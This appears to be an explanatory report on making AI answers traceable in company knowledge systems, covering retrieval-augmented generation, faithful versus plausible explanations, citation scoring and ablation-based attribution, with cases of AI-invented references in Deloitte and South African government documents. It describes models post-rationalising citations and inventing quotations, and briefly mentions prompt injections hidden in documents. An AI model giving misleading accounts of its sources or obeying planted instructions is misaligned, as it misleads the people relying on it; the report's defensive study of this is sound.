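# Designing transparent and traceable AI reasoning in organisational knowledge systems

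## What does it mean to trace an AI system's answer?

An organisational knowledge system is software that members of an organisation use to store, find and draw conclusions from its documents and records. Search engines and document archives have long done part of this job. Newer systems add a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, so an employee can type a question and get a written answer instead of a list of files. *Through the Looking-Glass* (Cortiñas-Lorenzo, Lindley and colleagues, 2024) describes a wider category that includes any system that uses algorithms that learn from data to extract and surface knowledge. Such a system may also link related documents or identify who in a company knows about a topic.

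Tracing an answer means working back from it to the documents that support it, the steps the software ran, or the computation inside the model that wrote it. An organisation can succeed at one of these and fail completely at another.

Suppose an employee asks the company's assistant whether she may extend a supplier contract by €40,000 without a new tender. The 2024 purchasing policy allowed extensions of up to €50,000, but a 2026 policy replaced it and lowered the limit to €30,000, with no exception for older contracts. The assistant answers yes and cites the 2024 policy.

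### How the system produces an answer

Assistants of this kind usually rely on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches passages from a document store and a language model then writes an answer from them. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain that RAG is used because training fixes what a model knows in its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and that training did not include a company's own files.

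Before anyone asks a question, the system converts the documents to plain text and cuts them into chunks. The simplest method puts a fixed number of tokens (words or parts of words) in each chunk, with a small overlap between neighbouring chunks. This is crude because a cut can separate related text, such as a spending limit and its exceptions. A separate embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that chunks with similar meanings get similar vectors. The system stores these vectors in an index. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also recommends keeping headings, timestamps and authorship as metadata. For a purchasing policy, the timestamp may be the most important information in the file.

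When a question arrives, the embedding model turns it into a vector too. The system compares the question's vector A with each chunk's vector B, commonly by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(\theta) = \frac{\mathbf{A} \cdot \mathbf{B}}{\|\mathbf{A}\| \|\mathbf{B}\|}$$

The value is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The system keeps the chunks with the highest scores. The basic system that *VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) uses as a baseline has 512-token chunks and keeps the five best. Many systems also run a keyword search, which is more reliable for names and contract numbers, and some use another model to reorder the candidates. *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (Kim et al., 2026) calls retrieval the primary decision-making component of a RAG system. That seems right, because a passage that retrieval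 leaves out cannot inform the answer, however good the model is.

The software then normally pastes the chosen passages into the model's prompt alongside the question, and the model writes its answer one token at a time. The model computes a probability for every possible next token from all the text so far, the software picks one and appends it, and the calculation repeats. The parameters and the pasted passages both enter into every calculation, and the finished sentence does not show which of them mattered. If the prompt asks for citations, the model generates "Purchasing Policy 2024" the same way it generates the rest of the sentence, without looking up where the claim came from.

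An agent repeats the cycle, and the model chooses during the run whether to search, what words to use, which source to search, and when to stop, whereas in a fixed pipeline a designer sets the order of the steps. An agent may also call tools, meaning other software. For the tender question, it might search the policies, query the purchasing database for earlier extensions of the same contract, and search the policies again using what it found. This freedom also creates more ways to fail, since the loop can end one search too early. Tang and colleagues make a related point about the steps before retrieval, where a system decides whether to search and rewrites the question. They note that a bad decision there still produces an answer, but a weaker one, with no sign of which step weakened it.

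### Transparency, explainability, traceability and auditability

People often use these four words for one another, but a system can have one of the properties and lack the next.

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards institute's framework for managing AI risk, defines transparency as the extent to which information about an AI system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it. If the vendor of the purchasing assistant published the model's parameters, the prompt and the full list of indexed documents, the assistant would be about as transparent as such software gets. The employee still could not work out from billions of numbers how it had arrived at the answer yes. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and colleagues write that seeing does not automatically bring the understanding people need to act.

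Explainability concerns how a system operates. NIST ties it to a representation of the system's mechanisms, and the European *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020) requires that a person without technical training be able to follow the explanation. An online form with a single rule, "above €30,000, hold a tender", easily meets this standard. But the form is explainable without being traceable if it keeps no log and someone has since changed the threshold, because nobody can establish what answer a colleague got from it last March.

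*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct which artefacts, configurations and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time. The definition in the international software standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, quoted in *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), is less demanding. It defines traceability as the degree to which one can establish a relationship between two or more entities, such as a requirement and the test that verifies it. The link from the assistant's "yes" to the 2024 policy meets this second definition, although the policy no longer justifies that answer.

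A traceable system may still fail an audit. Suppose the team that runs an assistant keeps complete logs but can edit them and gives outsiders no access. The team can reconstruct any answer, but an independent examiner can't see the logs or trust that they are unaltered. Auditability is the capacity for systematic and independent evaluation against standards fixed beforehand. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, hold that a system can be auditable without being transparent or explainable. For example, an auditor with reliable logs could compare 200 old answers about purchasing with the policy in force when each was given, and report an error rate even if the model were opaque. Verma and colleagues add that transparency and explainability make an audit more effective.

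### Plausible and faithful explanations

Suppose the employee asks why the answer is yes, and the assistant replies that the policy sets a limit of €50,000 and her extension falls below it. That explanation makes sense, but it may have little to do with how the model reached its answer.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that led to the model's output. They illustrate the difference with a fictional system that explains its output by highlighting parts of its input. It highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights than without them, because a silly-looking explanation would warn them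 off a wrong answer, even though the highlighted text had no bearing on the system's decisions. An explanation can therefore help people while being unfaithful, and a test that measures only how well people perform with it would not show that it is unfaithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge by inspection whether an explanation is faithful to the model's real reasoning, since anyone who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not have needed it. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful, such as when a judge sees a prediction of reoffending and mistakes the attached explanation for the model's real reasoning.

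They also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree. Every explanation simplifies, so it will depart from the model's actual process on some inputs, and it should be judged by whether it is faithful enough for a given task. Recent work on language models that explain themselves fits this view. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that the explanations of the best-performing models corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions that other models had made about their behaviour, but it also found some highly misleading explanations.

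### Three things to trace

Separate names help distinguish the things an organisation might trace. The three labels below are this report's own, and other writers divide the subject differently.

A *source trace* is the set of links from each claim in an answer to the passages that support it. A reader can check the trace by opening those passages.

A *process record* is the stored account of what the system did in a particular run: the query, the retrieved passages, the versions of the model and documents, the tool calls, the output and any human review. Ojewale and colleagues describe an imagined bank whose customer followed a chatbot's advice on a mortgage, but the bank's own underwriters then called the product unsuitable. To investigate, the bank needs to know which model version, prompt template and settings were live that day, and who had approved them. In many companies, that information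 is scattered across configuration files, logs and email threads.

An *internal trace* describes the computation inside the model that produced the answer. A process record covers the model's input and output text, but not the computation between them.

All three apply to a single citation. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful when the model received the cited document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally influenced the statement. A process record shows whether the model received the document. Reading the passage at the end of the source trace shows whether it supports the statement, and support alone makes the citation *correct*. Causal influence is the hardest to establish. If a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document that says so, the output looks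 the same whether the model took the answer from the document or learned it in training and then attached a document that agreed. Wallat and colleagues call the second case post-rationalisation.

### Tracing the tender answer

The employee clicks on the citation and finds a sentence that allows extensions of up to €50,000 without a tender. The citation is correct, because the passage supports the answer for a €40,000 extension, but the answer is wrong because the limit is now €30,000. A citation is correct if the passage supports the statement, even if the passage is no longer in force, and readers can rarely tell from the text of an old policy that a newer one has replaced it. Checking every link in the source trace could therefore make the employee more confident in a wrong answer.

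The process record would show her, or whoever investigates, that the 2026 policy was never among the retrieved passages. This can easily happen because similarity scores measure what a text is about, and two versions of a policy are about the same thing. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that when a policy changes from "30 days" to "60 days", both versions score almost identically against a question, and a retriever without information about time cannot tell them apart. Because the retriever returns only five passages, a few old guidance notes that quote the 2024 limit could crowd out the new policy. Alternatively, nobody may have added the new policy to the index. The answer would look the same in either case, which is a reason to store the index version along with the list of passages.

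Huwiler and colleagues measured the effect on software manuals with several versions. On questions about a particular version, ordinary RAG answered 55% correctly, while a system that stores the links between versions and filters by them answered 100% correctly. The exact gap deserves little weight because there were only 20 such questions and the language models are now old. A system also cannot simply prefer the newest document, because some rules, including ones in the test documents in *TimelyRAG* (2026), let certain parties keep to an older version after a newer one has appeared.

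Stronger models have not removed the difficulty. In one case from *MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026), a revised memo corrected an interview count from 43 to 34 and added a new row with the value 23, while another record still held 32. When asked about the new row, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in that evaluation, answered 34 instead of 23. The workspace held the right number alongside several wrong ones, whereas in the tender case the right number never reached the model. Scoring only the final answer would count both as the same error. Tang and colleagues criticise common RAG tests for this, because they mix up evidence that the model ignored with evidence that the system never retrieved. The remedies also differ, since better retrieval would help with the tender but might do nothing for the interviews.

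The process record shows that the 2024 passage was in the prompt, but it cannot prove that the passage influenced the answer. The model may have compared €40,000 with the limit in the passage, or it may have produced the yes from general patterns in its training data and then added the most suitable reference available. Either way, the employee would break the current policy by following the answer. The difference matters to the people who maintain the assistant. If the model relied on the passage, replacing it with the 2026 policy should correct the answer, but if it did not, the wrong answer could persist after the update. Only an internal trace could show directly what happened in that run, though the maintainers could gather indirect evidence by, for example, changing the limit in the passage to €35,000, asking again, and seeing whether the answer changes to no.

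## Why do knowledge workers need to trace AI answers?

An employee about to sign a €40,000 contract extension needs to trace the AI's answer first, because that is her last chance to notice that the policy has changed. If an auditor asks in 2027 why the company skipped the tender, she will need the trace to show what she relied on. When the purchasing team replaces a policy, it needs traces to find the decisions based on the old one. A colleague who disagrees with her, or who is handling a similar contract, needs to see her reasoning so that he can challenge or reuse it.

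A trace that meets one of these needs may not meet the others. A link to the passage is enough for a quick check before signing, but it won't help the auditor if someone has since edited the document. A log that is enough for the auditor may not help the colleague understand why the company has this limit.

### Do workers check what they get?

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. They recruited participants through the online platform Prolific and asked each for three examples of using it in their own work. Participants said they had thought critically in 555 (59%) of the 936 examples that remained after the researchers removed vague and duplicate answers.

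This figure does not measure how often people check AI output, because participants also counted setting a goal, rewording a prompt or changing the tone of an email as critical thinking. The researchers had also shown them examples of critical thinking beforehand, which may have made them more likely to report it. In their written answers, 114 participants described comparing the output with outside material such as manuals or websites, and only 23 described checking the sources that the tool itself had cited. Others may have done so without mentioning it. Nearly all participants used ChatGPT, so the results may not apply to assistants that search a company's own files and link to them. The tools they described are also now several generations old.

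Participants were less likely to report thinking critically when they were more confident that the AI could do the task. They rated this confidence on a five-point scale for each example, and each extra point was associated with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking. If 75% of people at one level of confidence reported it, the statistical model would predict 60% one level up. Participants' confidence in their own ability to do the task had the opposite association, with odds about 30% higher per point.

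Those are correlations, and skipping a check is sensible when the tool handles the task well. The survey did not measure whether the outputs were right, so it cannot separate sensible trust from overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. There is some sign that overreliance is a real danger. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) cites research from the same year in which knowledge workers with AI help were more likely to give wrong solutions to a task beyond the system's abilities.

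Participants also explained why they had not thought critically, or what had made it difficult. Trust in the tool was the most common reason (83 people), while 58 had trouble inspecting the answer, often because they did not know the subject, and 44 lacked time. A sales representative with a daily quota wrote that they did not "have much room to ponder over the result". Someone who wrote marketing pages left verification to another part of the team. A link to the exact passage would help people who lack time and some of those who don't know where to look, but it does little for someone who already trusts the answer and sees no reason to click.

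### When does a check pay?

A check is worth making when the loss it can be expected to prevent exceeds the cost of the time it takes:

$$p \times d \times C > w \times t$$

Here *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check catches the error, *C* is the cost of acting on a wrong answer, *w* is the cost of a minute of work, and *t* is the number of minutes.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of the assistant's answers are wrong, checking the cited passage catches half of the errors, and a minute of the employee's time costs €1. With a link to the exact passage, the check takes 2 minutes. Without one, it takes 20 minutes, because she has to find the policy on the intranet and read until she reaches the right clause.

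| Cost of a wrong answer | Expected saving from a check | Worth 2 minutes (€2)? | Worth 20 minutes (€20)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| €50 | €1.25 | No | No |
| €300 | €7.50 | Yes | No |
| €10,000 | €250 | Yes | Yes |

Checking the answer is worthwhile if the possible loss is above €80 with the link, or above €800 without it. The link therefore matters most for questions between those amounts, which are probably a large part of office work. Without it, a possible loss of €300 doesn't justify a 20-minute check, and most people won't do one. For a €10,000 contract, she should check either way, and the link only saves her 18 minutes.

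However, the employee does not know *p* and acts on her own guess. If she believes that only 1% of answers are wrong, even the 2-minute check looks like a waste on the €300 question, because it seems to save €1.50. This would fit the pattern that Lee and colleagues found. She may also weigh time against mistakes differently from her employer, because the minutes come out of her own day, while the company pays for the mistake, perhaps years later and out of another department's budget.

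The error in the tender answer is among the half that this check misses, because only a search for a newer policy would reveal it. Suppose that search takes another 20 minutes and catches 60% of the errors that survived the first check. It would still save about €150 on average on a €10,000 risk, well above its cost. But after a successful click on the citation, she may feel that she has already checked. For this kind of error, a notice beside the passage that a 2026 policy has replaced it would be more useful than the link and take only seconds to read.

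### Two reports with invented sources

The same need arises on a larger scale when an organisation publishes a document that others will act on. In December 2024, Australia's employment department commissioned the consulting firm Deloitte to review the IT system behind the Targeted Compliance Framework, which automates welfare penalties. The contract was originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025.

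On 22 August 2025 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations forwarded Deloitte a journalist's query about the report's references, according to letters and emails the department later released under freedom-of-information rules. The report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them on five different pages. According to the journalist, Crawford had confirmed that neither existed. She had written blog posts with similar titles and a book with a different title. The report also gave the wrong title for an article by Terry Carney. The journalist objected that the report used this article to support a modular software design, although the article was about the conditions attached to welfare. Paoli (2025) wrote in *Fortune* that the report also contained a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment.

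Deloitte acknowledged that it had used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a court case, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. The department had agreed to AI tools only for analysing computer code. It demanded that Deloitte refund the last instalment of A$97,587.11, and a spokesperson later confirmed the refund to CFO Dive.

A source trace would have exposed the nonexistent books immediately, because there would have been no pages to link to. Opening the judgment would have shown that the quotation was not in it. The Carney article would have been harder to check, because the link would have led to a real journal article, and only someone who read it and understood the subject could have told whether it supported the report's point.

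A process record would have helped with a separate dispute over whether Deloitte had disclosed the cause of the errors. Deloitte told Australia's Department of Finance that it had informed the employment department of the cause. The employment department replied that Deloitte had spoken only of poorly transcribed references and never mentioned AI. A log of which tool completed each footnote and who approved the result would have shown the cause without anyone having to recall a conversation.

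Neither trace would have shown whether Deloitte was right about the IT system. The firm corrected the references and the case summary, and said that none of its findings or recommendations changed. This may well be true, because a finding about software can be based on the code rather than on a law book. But outsiders could not check this without knowing which sources each finding was based on.

In late April 2026, South Africa's Department of Home Affairs announced the suspension of two senior officials over the reference list in its revised white paper on citizenship, immigration and refugee protection, which the Cabinet had recently approved. News24 journalists had checked 148 references and found 102 fake or non-existent, according to allAfrica's *South Africa: Home Affairs Suspends Two for Fake AI Policy Research* (2026). Legalbrief's *Officials suspended over AI hallucinations in policy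 paper* (2026) distinguishes references that nobody could find from those with mismatched authors, titles, dates or links, so the 102 may include distorted versions of real works.

In *Home Affairs suspends two officials over AI use*, the Department of Home Affairs initially said that someone seemed to have generated the reference list and attached it after the paper was written, since the text cited none of the entries. The department withdrew the list and hired two law firms, one to run the disciplinary process and another to review every policy document since 30 November 2022. It said the policy itself was not materially affected, because it had been developed in consultation with the public and other departments.

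If this is right, the white paper is a case of post-rationalisation by people rather than by a model. No sentence in the white paper pointed to a reference, so anyone who tried to trace a claim would have noticed immediately that they couldn't. A process record could have shown when the reference list entered the document and what produced it, which is what the department asked an independent inquiry to find out. To judge whether the new rules for refugees were good, a critic would want the consultation responses and the reasons for accepting some and rejecting others, which neither a process record nor a perfect reference list would have contained.

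The Citizen's *Two Home Affairs officials suspended after AI 'hallucinations' found in policy paper* reported that South Africa's draft national AI policy also contained fictitious references, which the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, blamed on AI-generated citations that nobody had properly verified. He announced the policy's withdrawal in April, and ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) covered the formal notice in June.

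### Organisational memory and lost reasons

Deloitte could say which footnotes it had changed, but working out which conclusions depend on a source is much harder unless someone recorded that link when they drew the conclusion.

If the purchasing team adds the 2026 policy to the assistant's index, future answers should improve, but the old ones will remain in emails, memos and signed contracts. If the process records list the passages behind each answer, the team can find every answer for which the system retrieved the 2024 policy. The list will include some answers the policy didn't affect, because a passage can be in the prompt without changing the answer. It will also miss decisions that relied on the policy indirectly. If the employee pasted the assistant's "yes" into a memo and a colleague relied on the memo, the colleague's decision depends on the 2024 policy too, but no log of the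 assistant's runs connects them. The assistant may also index the memo and cite it to the next person who asks.

Organisational memory is the knowledge from an organisation's past that its members can still use. Some of it is in files and databases, but a good deal is in routines and in the heads of people who were there. In *A Framework for Exploring the Consequences of AI-Mediated Enterprise Knowledge Access*, Gausen, Mitra and Lindley (2024) count as knowledge both the products of knowledge work and the "know how" people need to do their work, such as knowing whose expertise to draw on. They also note the distinction between explicit knowledge, which people have put into words, and tacit knowledge, which they may not be able to.

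An organisation's memory loses reasons more easily than decisions. A policy has to state the limit of €30,000 for people to follow it, but it works just as well without an explanation. Perhaps the finance director lowered the limit after two suppliers had expanded small contracts into large ones. She explained this in a meeting and everyone agreed, but the minutes recorded only the new limit. The options that the meeting rejected left even less of a trace. Writing all this down would have taken her time that week, for the benefit of somebody she might never meet. Once she changes jobs, colleagues can no longer easily ask her for the reason.

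People need the actual reasons for a decision in order to contest it or reuse the thinking behind it. No document explains why the limit is €30,000, so the assistant cannot retrieve the reason when a new employee asks for it. A careful system would say that the files don't explain it. A less careful one might say that the limit ensures fair competition and value for money, which is plausible but could appear in any purchasing policy. The employee could not usefully argue with that answer because it leaves out the two suppliers. If she knew the real reason, she could object that her supplier has never extended a contract before, or notice that the same trick is possible with consultancy contracts and propose a limit there.

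AI systems can make this loss worse even when the documents are good. Gausen and colleagues use the term "disturbed relationality" for taking a piece of knowledge out of the setting that gave it meaning. Their examples are a system that does not track whether a document is a draft and one that presents knowledge without its author. A draft policy with a limit of €60,000 is wrong if the system presents it without the word "draft". Without the author's name, the new employee does not know whom to ring.

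AI assistants also create a new way for organisations to lose the reasons behind a decision. An employee may spend an hour comparing three suppliers with an assistant, then file a single paragraph that names the winner. Unless the organisation keeps the conversation with the decision, the next buyer has to repeat the comparison. Even the conversation may not include the employee's real reason for her choice, since it records only what she typed and what the model wrote.

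### The case against more tracing

All of this takes time. The finance director would have to write down her reasons, and someone would have to mark old policies as replaced. Gausen and colleagues describe the risk of "work intensification", where workers have to maintain a system and feed it data on top of their existing jobs. Checking answers also takes readers' time. With the invented numbers above, 100 two-minute checks take 200 minutes and catch two or three errors. People may reasonably stop clicking after enough checks that turn up nothing. A system that attaches four passages to every sentence can also leave the reader with more text than the policy itself contained. Lee and colleagues found that when people looked things up, effort moved from gathering information to verifying it, so some of the time the assistant saves goes to verification.

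Tracing also exposes employees, because a process record stores their questions, which show what they don't know or are worried about. The purchasing employee asked in good faith whether she could skip a tender, but a suspicious investigator might think she was looking for a loophole. Another worker might ask how to report a manager, or how long she can be ill before her pay drops. If staff believe that managers read these records, some will stop asking or use a chatbot on their own phone, leaving the organisation with no record.

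Source traces expose the people who write the documents. Gausen and colleagues warn about systems that measure expertise by the number of documents someone has written on a subject. A count of how often the assistant cites each person would be just as easy to produce and no better, because it would favour people who write everything down over those whom colleagues phone for help. The harms they list include both presenting knowledge without its author and collecting data about workers that they did not agree to share. Showing more names reduces the first harm but may worsen the second. Their framework is based on a literature review and two workshops with colleagues, so it identifies possible harms but not how often they occur.

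Cortiñas-Lorenzo and colleagues compare AI knowledge systems to a looking-glass, a mirror that distorts what it reflects. Workers can see *into* the system to learn how it operates, and they also see *through* it when it shapes how they view their colleagues and themselves. If the assistant never cites the legal team's notes on purchasing, people may conclude that the legal team has little to offer on the subject, and the legal team may start to believe it too.

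They argue that explaining the software, which they call system transparency, is therefore too narrow. For the purchasing assistant, this would cover how it ranks passages and where it tends to fail. They add procedural transparency, which covers how the system operates within the organisation. Here that would include who chooses the documents and who may read the questions. Transparency of outcomes covers the effects of using the system over the long run, such as whether the same few authors end up with all the enquiries. The argument draws on published research and the researchers' experience at a large technology company, and it has not been tested as a design. Still, it addresses a problem that a purely technical account of tracing would miss, which is that an employee could trace every answer to its source without knowing that her manager receives a weekly list of her questions.

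Cortiñas-Lorenzo and colleagues use "transparency" for decisions about what to conceal as well as what to reveal, and the needs of different readers suggest what each should see. Before signing, the employee needs the passage and its status, but not the names of others who asked the same thing. The purchasing team needs to know which decisions to reopen, and could contact their owners without reading whole conversations. An auditor may need the full record of one contract, including who asked what and when. Even where the law requires an organisation to keep such records, the organisation can restrict who opens them and log each access.

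## How can each claim in an answer be tied to its source?

Software can create the links in a source trace before, while, or after the model writes the answer. The timing affects what a link proves. Some prove only that a document exists, while others prove that the model had the passage in its prompt or that a quotation matches the source word for word.

### Ways to attach a source

In the simplest method, the model writes the whole answer without citations, and a search then finds a document for each statement. If the model writes that extensions of up to €50,000 need no tender, the software links that sentence to the passage with the highest similarity score. The document exists, because it came from the index, but it may not support the sentence. The 2026 policy, with its limit of €30,000, would score almost as high as the 2024 one. An advantage of the method is that it works on any text,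 including one that a person wrote years ago.

Wallat and colleagues call citations of this kind unfaithful by design, because the search that produced them played no part in writing the answer. They apply the term even to systems that retrieve documents before writing, if a second, independent search supplies the citations. That search may well return a passage that did influence the answer, but the software cannot detect when it does.

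A system can instead ask the model to cite as it writes. The software numbers the passages in the prompt and tells the model to put a passage number after each statement. Some developers also train models to do this. If the prompt contains five passages and the model cites number seven, a program can catch the mistake. Every citation that passes this check points to a passage that was in the prompt, which searching for sources afterwards does not guarantee. It may still be the wrong passage, because the model generates the number in the same way as the words around it. Wallat and colleagues say that such citations may reflect how the model reached its answer, but are not guaranteed to.

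In a stricter procedure, the model first copies out the sentences it needs, and a second call writes the answer from them. If the second prompt contains the question and the quotations but not the documents, the answer cannot draw on any other retrieved passage, though it can still draw on what the model learned in training. The employee has less to read, because each link leads to a single sentence. But the answer can miss important context that the model did not copy. If the policy exempts emergency repairs in the sentence after the limit, and the model copies only the limit, the second call has no access to the exemption.

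A model that copies out a quotation generates it token by token, so it can change a word or invent the whole sentence. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) uses a program to do the copying instead. The program splits a text into sentences and gives each one an ID. The model returns only IDs, and the program discards any that do not exist and looks up the sentences for the rest, so the model cannot invent a quotation. If every quotation in Deloitte's report had gone through such a program, the fabricated one attributed to the court judgment could not have appeared there.

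The model can still pick an irrelevant sentence, or one that means little without the sentences around it. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "He served as its CEO from 2006-2010", which supports a claim about John Smith and Company X only if the reader knows who "he" is and which company "its" refers to.

### Citation precision and citation recall

Researchers usually score the citations in an answer with two measures. Citation precision is the share of citations whose passage supports the statement. Citation recall is the share of all statements that have supporting citations:

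$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{citations that support their statement}}{\text{all citations}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{statements that their citations support}}{\text{all statements}}$$

Suppose the purchasing team has added the 2026 policy to the index, and the assistant now gives the employee an answer with four statements and five citations.

| Statement | Cited passage | Does it support the statement? |
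|---|---|---|
| 1. The limit for an extension without a tender is €30,000. | 2026 policy | Yes |
| | 2025 guidance note | No, it gives €50,000 |
| 2. The limit was €50,000 until the 2026 policy replaced the 2024 one. | 2024 policy | Yes, for the old limit |
| | 2026 policy | Yes, for the replacement |
| 3. Contracts signed before 2026 are not exempt. | Page on archiving contracts | No, it does not mention the limit |
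| 4. An extension of €40,000 therefore needs a new tender. | None | |

Three of the five citations support their statements, so precision is 60%. The citations support statements 1 and 2 but not 3 or 4, so recall is 50%. All four statements are nevertheless true. Statement 4, which the employee will act on, follows from statement 1, but she has to work that out herself.

The result depends on how the evaluator treats statement 2, where each passage supports only half of the statement. An evaluator who requires each passage to support the whole statement on its own would reject both citations, and precision would fall to 20% and recall to 25%. A published score therefore means little unless the evaluator explains how to count passages that support a statement only in combination.

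Unnecessary citations can also raise an answer's scores. Wallat and colleagues give an example in which the question is how long a character in *The Choice* was in a coma. The answer has five citations for the words "novel" and "the choice", but none for the duration, three months. If the assistant opened its answer with "You asked about extending a supplier contract" and cited five documents about extensions, precision would rise from 60% to 80% and recall from 50% to 60%.

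Neither measure shows whether the answer is right. The assistant's original answer, which made one statement and cited the 2024 policy for it, would score 100% on both.

### Checking support automatically

A person can check five citations in a few minutes, but an organisation that wants to test thousands of answers needs a program. The program usually splits each answer into claims and tests each claim against a passage.

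Splitting an answer into claims is hard because sentences depend on each other. For example, a reader can't check "It was €50,000 until then" without the sentence before it. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) ask for claims that are atomic (they make one assertion), faithful to the original text and decontextualised (they can be understood on their own). Each claim must also be verifiable and be a statement rather than a question. Statement 2 in the table would become two claims, one about the old limit and one about the replacement. A checker could then test each against a single passage, which removes much of the argument over how to count.

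The next step is to test whether the passage entails the claim, meaning that a careful reader would conclude from the passage alone that the claim is true. "Extensions above €30,000 require a tender" entails that an extension of €40,000 requires one. "Large extensions require a tender" doesn't, because it leaves "large" undefined. Many checkers use a natural language inference (NLI) model, which takes a passage and a claim and estimates the probability that the passage entails the claim. The evaluator chooses a threshold, such as 0.5 or 0.9, and counts anything above it as support. A general language model can do the same job if the prompt asks for a verdict.

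Checking claims against long documents involves trade-offs. AlignScore, one of the NLI checkers that Metropolitansky and Larson tested, cuts a document into chunks of about 350 tokens and scores each against the claim. If half of the evidence is in chapter 2 and half in chapter 9, no chunk will entail the claim. A checker with larger chunks keeps more of the evidence together, but it may overlook one relevant sentence among hundreds. Martin-Boyle and colleagues save money in some stages by filtering the text with a cheap similarity search before running a language model on what remains, but the search may leave out the right passage.

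People also disagree about what a text implies. Metropolitansky and Larson had five people judge claims against news articles. The judges' agreement was 0.49, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. It rose to 0.68 for claims where no judge had reported being unsure. Some apparent errors by an automatic checker are therefore real disagreements about how to read the text.

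A check that starts from the answer can't find what the answer left out. If the policy also requires the finance director's signature on every extension, an answer that never mentions this could pass every test above. PaperTrail extracts claims from both the answer and the source documents, and marks source claims that are missing from the answer. It does this for research papers, where claims and evidence follow a more regular pattern than in many office documents.

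### Removing passages to find the cause

Entailment checks do not show whether the model used the 2024 policy. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of attribution. Corroborative attribution means finding sources that support a statement, and all the methods above do this. Contributive attribution means finding the sources that caused the model to write the statement. If the model misreads a passage, a corroborative method may find nothing, because no passage supports the mistake, but a contributive method should find the misread passage.

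ContextCite does this by ablation, which means taking something away and measuring what changes. It splits the text in the prompt into *d* sources, usually sentences, and removes a random selection. The vector *v* records the selection, with a 1 for each source that stays and a 0 for each that goes. The model does not write a new answer. The software gives it the shortened text *C* with the same question *Q*, and calculates how probable the original answer *R* would now be:

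$$f(v) = p_{\text{LM}}(R \mid \text{ABLATE}(C, v), Q)$$

Probabilities are awkward for a linear model because they cannot go below 0 or above 1, so ContextCite converts them to a scale without limits, the logit. It repeats the removal *n* times and fits a linear model to the results:

$$g(v) = \log\frac{f(v)}{1 - f(v)} \approx b + w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + \dots + w_d v_d$$

$$\hat{w}, \hat{b} = \arg\min_{w,b} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(g(v^{(i)}) - b - w \cdot v^{(i)}\right)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{d} |w_j|$$

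Each source's weight is its attribution score. The last term, which makes this a LASSO regression, penalises large weights and pushes most of them to zero. This is appropriate because Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a statement usually depends on only a few sources. The penalty also lets the method work with few removals. In one of their examples, 32 were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

Suppose the assistant gives the answer "yes" a probability of 0.9 when the 2024 limit is in the prompt and 0.1 when it is not. The logits are about 2.2 and −2.2, so the sentence with the limit gets a weight of about 4.4. The maintainers could then expect an updated policy to change the answer. If the probability fell only from 0.9 to 0.88, the weight would be about 0.2, and the answer would probably still be "yes" after the update.

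Removing one source at a time would be simpler, but it needs a separate run for every source and fails when two sources contain the same information. If an old guidance note repeats the policy's €50,000 limit, the model can still find the limit in one document when the other is removed, so each would score zero. Random removal sometimes takes out both, and in this example each would get a weight of about 2.2. These weights show that both sources matter, but a linear model cannot represent that either alone would have been enough.

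The same difficulty arises when the model learned the answer in training. If it would output that Berlin is the capital of Germany with or without the document, the document scores near zero, even if the model took the answer from it in this run. Ablation shows what the answer depended on, which is not always how the model produced it. This is less of a problem for facts such as a company's own spending limit, which are unlikely to be in the training data.

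Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, on answering questions about Wikipedia articles, answering questions that required several documents, and summarising news. They measured how far the answer's probability fell when they removed the highest-scoring sentences, and checked whether the weights predicted the effect of new random removals. With 32 removals, ContextCite matched or beat every alternative they tested. One alternative scored each sentence by its similarity to the answer, which is how a search run after the answer is written typically picks citations. Similarity to an answer therefore appears to be an unreliable guide to which passage produced it.

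Attribution is most useful when it shows both which sources caused an answer and whether they support it. In another experiment, Llama-3-8B judged the accuracy of its own answers much better when it was given only the sentences with the highest ContextCite scores than when it was given the whole text. The method also located prompt injections, instructions that an attacker hides in a document to control the model's answer. The hidden instruction had the highest score more than 95% of the time. An organisation that indexes email or supplier documents could use the scores to investigate a strange answer.

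Thirty-two extra runs for each attributed sentence is a lot of computation for routine use, and later work has tried to reduce it. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates the effect of removing each source, for example by first using a smaller model to discard unpromising sources. Using a smaller model or discarding more sources makes this faster but less accurate.

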